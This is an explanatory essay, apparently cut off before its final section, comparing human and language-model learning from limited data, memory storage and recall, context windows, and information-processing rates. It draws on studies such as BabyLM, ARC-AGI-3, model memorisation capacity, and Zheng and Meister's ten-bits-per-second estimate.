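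The kind of text used for training has surprisingly little effect on how well the models learn. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 did equally well on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Few people would expect a baby to learn to talk as well from an encyclopedia as from conversation. Children may be using information that transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking and what they are pointing at.

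### Evolution as earlier training

A common objection is that a child doesn't start from nothing. A model begins training with random parameters, but evolution has shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years. If those years count as training, the child has had far more data than 100 million words.

Evolution does give people a head start. A newborn brain has specialised regions and a strong interest in faces and voices. But the genome is too small to contain anything like a trained network. It has about three billion letters, each storing two bits at most, so it holds no more than about 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at the usual precision, more than 2,000 times as much. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and it can't list the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections. English and algebra are also much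 too recent for evolution to have built in any knowledge of them.

So evolution probably supplied something closer to the network's design and learning rules than to its finished parameters. The design and rules can take up little space and still make a huge difference. A program that makes a network look for objects that persist over time could be very short, and it might save a learner millions of examples.

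Models have an equivalent of evolution, because researchers have spent decades trying out designs and keeping those that worked. GPT-BERT's lead over GPT-2 is one result. If evolution counts as part of a child's training, this search should count as part of a model's. The two are hard to measure in the same units, because both processes discard most of the variants they produce.

The objection is more about where fast learning comes from than about who learns fast. If evolution gave children an excellent way to learn language, they still have that advantage. Someone choosing between a person and an untrained network for a job with little data would still choose the person.

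### What infants see and do

Children also learn from much more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to some 115 trillion bytes. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, at about four characters each, come to 60 trillion bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in about twice as much data as Llama 3, despite encountering far fewer words.

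But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour looking at a bedroom wall sends as many bytes down the optic nerve as an hour at the zoo. Video compresses extremely well because each moment looks much like the one before, while written text is already a condensed account of what people found worth saying. Blind children learn to speak fluently, so language can't depend on all that visual data, though they still have touch, hearing and other people.

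Adding pictures has so far not helped language models much, though it should if sight were the main thing that text-only models lacked. Until 2025 the BabyLM Challenge had a category for models that learn from images as well as text, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), which announces the 2026 competition, notes that no entry in that category beat the organisers' baseline models. This is weak evidence about children, because the images in the 2025 competition were mostly captioned photographs, unlike a toddler's continuous view of the world. Charpentier and colleagues also say that models combining text and images remain hard to train at this size.

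Children can also choose what to learn from. A baby who repeatedly drops a spoon is testing what happens, including whether a parent picks it up. Pietro Perona, who studies computer vision at Caltech, argued on the same panel as Hinton that a learner has to intervene in the world to understand causes, because passive observation shows only which things tend to occur together. In 2025 the BabyLM organisers tested a much narrower form of interaction, letting small models learn from a larger model's feedback on their writing. Some entries beat the baselines, but none beat the best models that had learned from text alone.

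Counting sensory experience as data weakens the claim that people learn from 100,000 times less data than models. It doesn't establish that models learn more from the same amount, because nobody has shown that a network given a child's whole experience would learn what the child learns.

### Learning from examples in the context window

Hinton himself replies that researchers have compared the wrong things. In the CBMM discussion he said that people used to compare what an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network can learn from a little data. The undergraduate has about twenty years of experience to draw on. He expects much less difference between the undergraduate and a trained language model when each gets a few examples of a new task.

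This comparison is between two learners that have already been trained, and what the model learns from examples in its context window is usually lost once the text is gone. The model also needs a lot of training before it can learn this way. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models hadn't reliably acquired the ability, and they cite earlier work in which the necessary parts of a network formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In words, that is 19 to 38 times as many as a 13-year-old has encountered.

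#### The number game

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested quick learning with a game in which the player sees one to four numbers and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong with them. It compared existing answers from people with those of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, on 255 sets of example numbers.

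They also compared both with an ideal player that follows Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *X*) ∝ P(*X* | *h*) × P(*h*)

Here *X* is the set of examples and *h* is a possible concept, such as "even numbers" or "numbers from 10 to 20". P(*h*) is how plausible the concept was before the game began. P(*X* | *h*) is the chance of drawing those examples from that concept, which is higher for concepts that contain fewer numbers. Suppose the examples are 2 and 8. There are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). The chance of drawing these two examples, in order and allowing repeats, is 1/2,500 for even numbers and 1/36 for powers of two, so they favour powers of two by about 69 to 1. An 8 alone would favour powers of two by only about 8 to 1. The ideal player then averages the predictions of every concept, weighting each by its probability given the examples.

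People generalised from a single number, tending to accept numbers close to it and numbers that fit the same rule, such as being a multiple of five. GPT mostly accepted only the number it had seen. Its answers came closer to the ideal player's with more examples, and with four they were about as close as people's. Across all the sets, people's answers differed from the ideal player's by 0.36 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and GPT's by 0.56.

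The researchers found that GPT behaved most like a player that ignores plausibility and picks whichever concept makes the examples most likely. After the single example 15, that player picks "15 and nothing else", because any concept that includes other numbers makes 15 less likely. Most people would find that an odd concept for a game about kinds of number, and their sense of what is odd lets them guess a broader one.

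There are three reasons not to read too much into this result. The game has no correct answer after one example, so a cautious player isn't making a mistake. The ideal player is not a neutral standard, because psychologists developed it to describe how people play. And each human result averages at least nine people, while each GPT result averages ten runs of one model. If some people accept numbers near 15 and others accept multiples of five, the average will look as if each person considered both, even if nobody did.

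o1-mini is also old by now. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model generalised even less well, but Bazigaran and Sohn themselves call for tests of newer systems.

#### Rules with a right answer

A more recent experiment uses a task that has a right answer. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) wrote a text adventure called Hero's Journey, in which the player reads accounts of earlier quests and must work out the rule behind them. In one version, a guardian's class and role each have a value, and the two values add up to the size of weapon needed to defeat it. If a ranger counts for two and a berserker for one, a guardian who is both requires a weapon of size three. The accounts always contain enough information to determine the rule. The player gets only as many attempts as there are possibilities, and earns more credit for succeeding early.

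Averaged across eight kinds of task, people beat the strongest model by 13% on efficient success and by 30% on stating the rule in words. In some tasks, the strongest models chose weapons almost as well as people did. Replacing the fantasy vocabulary with invented words made little difference, so the models probably weren't relying on knowledge of rangers and berserkers from their training data.

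Only seven people took part, two of them linguists, and the models included smaller versions such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash. The result suggests that in mid-2026 trained people still learned rules faster than trained models of that class, but the most capable systems then might have done better.

### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's definition of intelligence is built around this kind of efficiency. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he judges the skill a system reaches in the light of what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the tasks were from that experience. In simplified form:

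efficiency on a task = skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, but one needs 10 hands and the other 1,000, the first is more intelligent with respect to that game. A player who already knew a nearly identical game would get less credit. The system's overall intelligence is its average learning efficiency over the tasks in question.

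Prior knowledge and experience are added together, so it makes no difference whether evolution counts as prior knowledge or as experience. Both count only as far as they help with the task. A billion pages about tax law wouldn't count against a model learning to juggle. But nobody can measure how much of a model's training, or of a person's childhood, helps with a given puzzle. Chollet's practical solution was to design tasks that are as unlike familiar ones as possible and that need only knowledge nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that small collections can be counted.

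ARC-AGI-3 follows this approach. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. Earlier versions of the test showed examples of a rule and asked the player to apply it. The new one consists of small games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win a series of levels that introduce new complications. The test therefore measures whether a player can gather its own examples as well as learn from them.

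#### How the score counts actions

Each move in the game counts as one action, but the thinking between moves doesn't count. Under the rule that the foundation published at launch, the score for a completed level is:

(actions by a human player ÷ actions by the machine)²

The human figure at launch was the second-lowest number of actions among people playing that level for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the machine needs 20, the machine scores 25%. If the machine needs 100, it scores 1%, even though it solved the level. A very low score can mean that a model failed or that it succeeded by trying nearly everything.

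People solved 100% of the games, but this figure isn't on the same scale as a model's score, which also depends on how few moves the model made. An average player who finished every level in twice as many moves as the human standard would score 25% by that formula. As with ARC-AGI-2, a model can do better than most people and still score well below 100%.

#### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The best model at the benchmark's launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised report, *ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

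The foundation published both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower one comes from its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and the foundation treats it as the figure for comparisons. The higher one comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context window. A long game produces more text than a model can use well, so it matters a great deal whether the software keeps the right information.

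The 62.7% figure is fairer for judging whether Astra learns better than a rival model. It is also reasonable to use 99.9% as a measure of what a machine can do when its makers set it up properly, since people play the game with their own memory rather than a standard one. The foundation doesn't claim that either result makes Astra an AGI.

Astra's score of 62.7% on the Standard harness would correspond to using about 26% more moves than the human standard if it had completed every level. It may instead have played some levels as well as people and failed others. Under either explanation, the results show that language models can learn unfamiliar rules from a little experience, though it was fair to conclude the opposite from the March scores. The results also make the number game a poor guide to today's best systems.

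These results are much weaker evidence about who learns more from the same amount of data over a lifetime, because the score counts the moves a model makes in a new game and leaves out the trillions of tokens it was trained on. The foundation keeps the games it uses for official scores off the internet, but a developer can still build thousands of similar games and train a model on them. Chollet's definition would count that practice as experience, but only the developer knows how much there was.

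## Who can hold more in memory?

A language model can state more facts than any person, but by default it forgets a conversation once the text leaves its context window. Whether people or models have the better memory depends on which kind of memory we compare. Storage capacity is how much information a system could hold. Recall is what it can produce when asked. Working memory is what it can use at one time while solving a problem. People and models differ most in a fourth kind, the ability to form new memories that last.

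### How many bits a model can store

Knowledge is hard to measure by counting facts, because some facts contain more information than others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained language models only on these biographies. A program picked each fact at random from a list, so the length of the list determined the number of bits. For example, there were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each contained log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The place of work added no bits because the employer determined it. Each person's details contained about 47 bits in total.

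After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the names and details of nearly four million people. With a little further training, it could answer questions such as when a particular person was born, so it had done more than memorize the sentences.

At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, but they guessed roughly how much knowledge those 20.5 billion words contain.

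Models reached two bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, they stored one bit per parameter. Rounding the finished parameters to four bits each reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Useless text reduced capacity the most. When it made up seven-eighths of the training data and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. When the useful text was marked, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, they stored half as much. Real training data contains many rare facts and a lot of worthless text, so commercial models may store well under two bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

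Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They first had to separate memorisation from generalisation, meaning what a model has learned about the patterns in its data. If a model correctly gives all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰, it may have stored the answer or worked it out. Morris and colleagues therefore compared the model with a reference model that already knew the general patterns:

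memorised bits = bits needed to store the text using the reference model − bits needed using both models

The compressor has both models available and uses whichever gives the text a higher probability. If the reference model needs 40 bits to store a sentence and the tested model needs 25, the tested model has memorised 15 bits of that sentence. If the tested model needs 45 bits instead, it has memorised nothing that the reference model couldn't predict.

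To find the most a model could memorise, the researchers trained models on random strings with no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each string 704 bits. One random string doesn't help predict another, so a model can predict these strings only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the total a model memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

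The two experiments may give different figures because their tasks differ. One only requires the model to continue a random string in its original form, while the other requires it to find a person's birth date from their name, however the sentence is worded.

On ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new ones. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for about every 500 of its 15 trillion training tokens. It therefore can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of its training text, though it can still recite passages that appeared many times.

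It is uncertain whether either figure applies to the largest models. Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They also trained models with up to 1.5 billion, but only to check a related prediction about how easily someone could tell whether a passage had been in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters is 50,000 times the size of the largest one in the capacity experiment. Capacity rose steadily with size across the range they tested, so it may well keep rising. But commercial models also go through later stages of training that neither experiment included.

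### Facts that large models can recall

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested much larger models on real facts. The 1,400 questions have seven levels of difficulty, from ones that even a very small model can answer to ones that hardly any model can. Some ask when a museum or university was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning, such as arithmetic with dates.

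Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small new models often match much larger old ones on reasoning tests. Better training can apparently teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, but the model still has to store any fact it can't infer from others.

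These results suggest that models keep storing more facts as they grow, far beyond the sizes in the capacity experiments. They don't show how many bits each parameter holds, because the scores measure only the percentage of correct answers. Li also used the scores to estimate the unpublished sizes of commercial models. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which suggests about 4.7 trillion parameters, but the error range is 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion. Li calibrated the upper end of the scale with only two open models of known size.

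The score also depends on how willing a model is to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, while the earlier Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%. Li thinks the newer model declined to answer more often, and doubts that it knew less. In the hardest group, which includes researchers whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, the best models were right about a quarter of the time, partly by luck.

No one person could match these models across all 1,400 questions. But the questions cover only published facts, and much of what people remember is never published, such as which stair creaks or what their sister is allergic to. Models remember far more public facts than any person, but each person knows thousands of private facts that no model could have learned.

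### How much people retain

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that an adult's memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes one method of estimating how much people remember, used by Landauer. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could help. To allow for lucky guesses, researchers often gave the same test to people who had never seen the material. Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they spent studying, and got about two bits per second whatever the material. At that rate, someone awake 16 hours a day would take in about three billion bits over 70 years, but would forget some of it. Merkle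 considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

An experiment with children shows how to convert a test score into bits. Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues (2017), in *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, showed four- and six-year-olds 100 pictures of objects for three seconds each. The children then had to pick the old picture from pairs of one old and one new, and were right 96.5% of the time when the two showed different kinds of object. Landauer's method treats each picture as if the brain stored it under a random code, so that a child has to guess only if the new picture has the same code as one of the 100 old ones. Half of the guesses will be right, so a child who is wrong 3.5% of the time must be guessing 7% of the time. That would happen if there were about 1,400 possible codes, and log₂ 1,400 is about 10.4 bits per picture.

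Adults do about as well with far more pictures. Standing, a psychologist, describes an experiment in which people saw 2,560 photographs once each and later picked the one they had seen from about 90% of pairs. Ferrara and colleagues cite a test in which people saw 10,000 scenes for five seconds each and were right 83% of the time. By Landauer's method, that is 14 to 15 bits per scene, or about three bits per second.

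These figures count only the information people need to tell one picture from another, which is far less than they would need to draw one. The brain may therefore store much more than these figures suggest. Merkle points out that Landauer's total also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) used a different approach and also got a small number. It estimated that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language. Nearly all of that is the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, at about 300 bits each, while grammar takes up only about 700 bits. The paper's highest estimate is 41 million bits, which would fit easily within Landauer's billion.

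The speed at which people process information also puts a rough limit on how much they could take in. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews measurements of perception, thought and action and estimates this speed at about 10 bits per second. Cook (2026) calculates in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts* that someone who absorbed information at this rate for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, would have stored less than four gigabytes (about 32 billion bits).

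### What the brain could hold

Counting the brain's connections gives a much larger figure. If the strength of each of its about 100 trillion synapses can store about five bits, together they could hold 500 trillion bits. Cook treats this as an upper bound.

The number of synapses in the brain is uncertain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, found published estimates ranging from 30 billion to 138 billion neurons and from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. These imply between 15 trillion and about 2,000 trillion synapses. Nowinski calculates that a computer would need between 0.14 and 95 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) to describe them all. That is the space needed for a wiring diagram, so it doesn't measure how much the brain remembers.

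Lasting memories may not be stored in synapses. Cook notes that every two weeks the hippocampus, which is important for memory, replaces most of the tiny spines that carry its synapses, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though the synapses involved break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that neurons may store memories through the activity of their genes, though he calls part of this idea speculation. If he is right, the number of synapses may have little to do with how much a brain can remember.

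### A trillion parameters against a brain

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 trillion bits. The table compares this with the human figures.

| Human figure | Bits | The model's 3.6 trillion bits, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million | About 290,000 times as much |
| What an adult retains (Landauer) | 1 billion | 3,600 times as much |
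| A century of intake at 10 bits per second (Cook) | 32 billion | About 110 times as much |
| Upper bound from synapses (Cook) | 500 trillion | 0.7% as much |

With Allen-Zhu and Li's two bits per parameter, the model's capacity would be 2,000 times Landauer's figure and 0.4% of the upper bound. The uncertainty about bits per parameter therefore matters little. The answer depends almost entirely on whether we count what people have retained or what their brains could physically hold.

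Neither comparison is quite fair, because 3.6 trillion bits is the most that such a model could memorise. Landauer estimated what people had remembered, and nobody knows how much more they could have learned with better teaching or a longer life. The synaptic figure is too high for a fair comparison, because it assumes that the brain uses all of its hardware for memory. The equivalent for a model is its file size. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 16 trillion bits, about 3% of the synaptic bound.

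The brain's hardware can probably store more than the model's, and Hinton's argument that chatbots learn more efficiently starts from the same premise. But the model very likely retains more knowledge. Even if it had filled only a hundredth of its capacity, it would hold 36 times as much as Landauer estimated an adult does.

People seem to use very little of their brains' storage capacity. The synaptic bound is 500,000 times Landauer's figure, while the file of a full model is only about four times the size of what the model can memorise. Landauer speculated that this surplus lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. If so, a brain that stored facts as densely as a language model might be worse at using them. No experiment described here tests that idea.

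### Working memory and context windows

Most people can repeat about seven random digits, or about 23 bits of information, after hearing them once. They do much better when they can group the digits into familiar chunks. Someone who notices that 1-9-4-5 is the year the Second World War ended remembers one thing instead of four. Psychologists therefore measure working memory in chunks, and usually find that people can hold only a few.

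Some models now accept a million tokens at a time, or about 750,000 words. That much text would compress to about 2.6 million bits at the rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia.

The forum post *One Minute Every Moment* uses memory competitions to estimate the upper end of human ability. Andrea Muzii memorised 630 random digits in five minutes, which is about 2,000 bits. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, so this is less than a minute of talk. The context window holds more than a thousand times as much. The 2,000-bit figure probably overstates Muzii's working memory, because memory champions rely heavily on long-term memory, turning digits into images they have practised for years.

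A context window is more like an open book on a desk than like working memory. A person with the same book could also look up any sentence in it, though far more slowly. Solving a problem depends on how much of the text a model can use together, which is often much less than the window holds.

In early tests of long-context memory, models had to find an odd sentence hidden in a long text. They soon did this almost perfectly, partly because the question repeated words from the sentence. A 2025 benchmark called NoLiMa removed that clue. For example, a model might read that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and then be asked who has been to Dresden, which requires knowing that the opera house is there. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts but only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window. Most of the other models scored less than half as well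 at that length as they had on short texts.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones handle long texts better. They still seem to benefit from help in choosing what to keep, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI's own software managed its context window.

People who read a long novel remember the plot but forget nearly all of the wording, and they don't hold the whole book in working memory. A model with the novel in its context window can quote any line exactly, which no ordinary reader can do, but it may be worse than a reader at connecting two distant scenes that have no words in common.

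### False recall

Both people and models sometimes recall things that never happened. Li regularly asks new models about Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

GPT-4o's mistake is typical. Models are trained to produce plausible continuations, and a model that hasn't stored a particular name but has learned the usual form of such names can invent one as fluently as it would give a real one. Li's scoring gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. This is another reason not to treat the scores as an exact measure of knowledge.

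People also fill gaps in their memory with plausible details. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "awake" and "dream". When people wrote down the words they remembered, they often included "sleep", which wasn't on the list, and many were sure they had heard it. The picture experiments are weaker evidence of false memories. In the test with 10,000 scenes, people chose the wrong scene 17% of the time, but they had to choose one of two, so many may have been guessing.

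We can't judge from these experiments whether people or models make more mistakes, because the tasks are too different. Roediger and McDermott picked their lists to produce errors, and Li picked obscure facts that a person would hardly try to recall. A fair test would ask both sides about material they had seen equally often, let them decline to answer, and penalise wrong answers. Outside the laboratory, people have a clear advantage in recognising what they don't know. Someone who has never heard of Hackergame usually says so, whereas a model may give a list of convincing but false names.

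### Why most models don't learn from use

In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (August 2026), Bostrom compares using today's AI to "working with a brilliant and extremely well-educated recruit" for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Unlike an employee, who can learn from a mistake, a model may repeat it every day because its parameters don't change as it works.

Companies have several reasons to keep the parameters fixed. Millions of people may use the same model, so a change that one user wants would affect everyone else, and private information from one conversation could turn up in another. Training a network on new material can also damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. And companies would have to repeat their safety tests if the model kept changing.

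The usual method of training is also badly suited to learning from a single event. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach their full capacity, while people recognised thousands of photographs after seeing each one once, for a few seconds. The two results aren't directly comparable, since recognising a picture is easier than stating a fact. A developer could get round part of the problem by having a model rewrite a new fact in hundreds of ways and then training on all of them, but people can remember what a colleague told them the day before without any such preparation.

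Developers have so far mostly added memory outside the model, using software that saves notes or past conversations, searches them when a new request arrives, and copies whatever looks relevant into the context window. This lets a model remember a user's address or the layout of a software project for months. A model with this software could also pass some of the memory tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero, if the software counts as part of the machine.

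For facts, such notes can be better than human memory. They don't fade, they keep the exact wording, and their owner can copy them to another machine. But the model has to find the right note among thousands, and a note doesn't help if nothing in the task prompts the model to search for it. Notes are also a poor way to store a skill. If a surgeon wrote down everything that happened in her first hundred operations, a beginner who read it all would still not operate as well as she does. People also need their notes less as a job becomes familiar, while a model with fixed parameters has to read its notes again every time.

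## Who processes information faster, and at what cost in energy?

A model that has to reread its notes before every task can do so quickly. It gets through a long report in seconds, while a person may need an afternoon. Whether the model is faster overall depends on whether we compare the speed of single components, the number of operations they all perform in a second, the rate at which information goes in and out, or the time it takes to finish a piece of work.

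### Neurons and transistors

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, and few can fire more than several hundred times a second. Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the average neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires only a few times a second. An AI chip runs at one to two billion cycles a second, so its transistors can switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

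Neurons are slow, but the brain uses a vast number of them at once, so the speed of a single neuron is a poor guide to how quickly a person can do something. The brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image, according to *Artificial Stupidity*, which reviews the limits of human thinking. If each neuron needs about five milliseconds to respond to the one before it, that leaves time for only about twenty steps in a row, while a computer program might take millions to analyse the same picture. Twenty steps can be enough because many neurons can work on different parts of the image at the same time. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, with 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses between them, according to textbook figures given in *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026).

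### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, despite the brain's many neurons. Meister told The Transmitter that one can think of this as the number of binary decisions a person makes in a second. Ten such decisions can select one of about a thousand equally likely actions.

To calculate the rate, they need to separate the differences that matter for a task from those that don't:

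information = H(A) − H(A | C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about which action a person will take next. H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It counts as noise, and is zero if the person does the task perfectly.

An advanced typist can copy 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English words average about five characters, and Shannon found that each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The typist therefore processes about 10 bits a second.

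2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Treating each keystroke as a choice among 32 equally likely keys, worth five bits, would therefore give much too high an answer. The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because this doesn't change the text.

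Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for other activities.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English narration | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards (2018 world record) | 18 |
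| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Blindfolded Rubik's Cube competitions help test whether slow finger movements explain the low rate at which people process information. Players study the cube first, then solve it without looking. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second while hardly moving his hands.

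The highest rates in the table are about five times the headline figure, so "10 bits" is only a rough order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister think the rate for speech is too high because it doesn't allow for all the redundancy in language. Other researchers report somewhat higher numbers. *The restless brain* puts the capacity of conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less.

The senses take in far more information than people act on. Each of the six million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. By that count, people act on about one bit in every hundred million they receive. The eye compresses the signal before sending it to the brain, so the ratio is smaller at the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister calculate that the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an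 estimate of 10 million, and *The restless brain* gives one million. Even the lowest of these figures is 100,000 times the rate of behaviour.

### What the ten bits leave out

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski responded in 2025 with a comment titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* says they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but object that it leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

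In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle likewise writes that perception and behaviour seem limited to less than 50 bits per second across a wide range of cognitive tasks. His company, Paradromics, makes brain implants, so it would gain more from showing that the brain can transmit information faster than fingers can type.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how a low rate of decisions can produce complicated behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube may choose only a few turns a second. Each turn requires the fingers to grip, push and correct their position, but practised movements, reflexes and the mechanics of the cube handle most of this. Zheng and Meister's measure counts only the choice of turn.

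This omission matters a great deal in a comparison between people and robots, because robots also have to keep their balance, but much less in a comparison with a language model that only reads and writes.

Zheng and Meister consider a different objection, that people unconsciously learn much more from what they see than they can report. They reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to seeing lines whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this perfectly means gaining only log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information. The example shows that a large change in experience can contain little information, but it concerns what the brain stores over months. It doesn't address Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection, which is about what the brain does from moment to moment.

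People also may not have a fixed rate at all. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time rises in step with the number of bits in a choice, which implies a constant rate. But *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* measured people following a moving target and found that their rate rose as the task became harder. Ten bits per second fairly describes people's rate on many tasks, but it isn't equivalent to a chip's clock speed.

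### The same calculation for a language model

Commercial language models typically write between several dozen and a few hundred tokens a second. Take 100 as an example. A token averages about four characters, so at the same one bit per character it carries four bits:

100 tokens per second × 4 bits per token = 400 bits per second

This is 40 times the typist's rate and about ten times the rate for speech. Specialised hardware is much faster. In May 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras chips. That would be 10,000 bits a second, or 1,000 times the typist's rate.

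These figures probably overstate the model's rate. Ordinary text carries roughly four bits per token, but a chatbot's writing tends to be more predictable because its later training makes it favour certain phrasings. At one bit per token, 100 tokens a second would carry only 100 bits. A chatbot may also take five paragraphs to give an answer that fits in a sentence. The typist's calculation excludes everything that doesn't affect the task, so a strict calculation for the model would have to exclude this padding.

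Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, all at 100 tokens a second, the user waits 55 seconds for 2,000 bits. That is about 36 bits per second, slightly slower than speech.

The human typist is only copying, whereas a novelist who writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day produces about 5,000 bits, or 0.17 bits per second. A model that reasons first and still delivers 36 bits per second is about 200 times faster, though this calculation does not measure the quality of the writing.

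Models have a larger advantage in reading than in writing, because they can process all the tokens in a document at once but have to write one token at a time. A model that reads a 100,000-token report in ten seconds takes in about 40,000 bits per second, roughly 1,000 times a person's reading rate. A person takes in far more than the model does if we count raw sensory input, which is a billion bits per second. But people use very little of that input, and a model may use only a small part of the report.

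### How much computing the brain does

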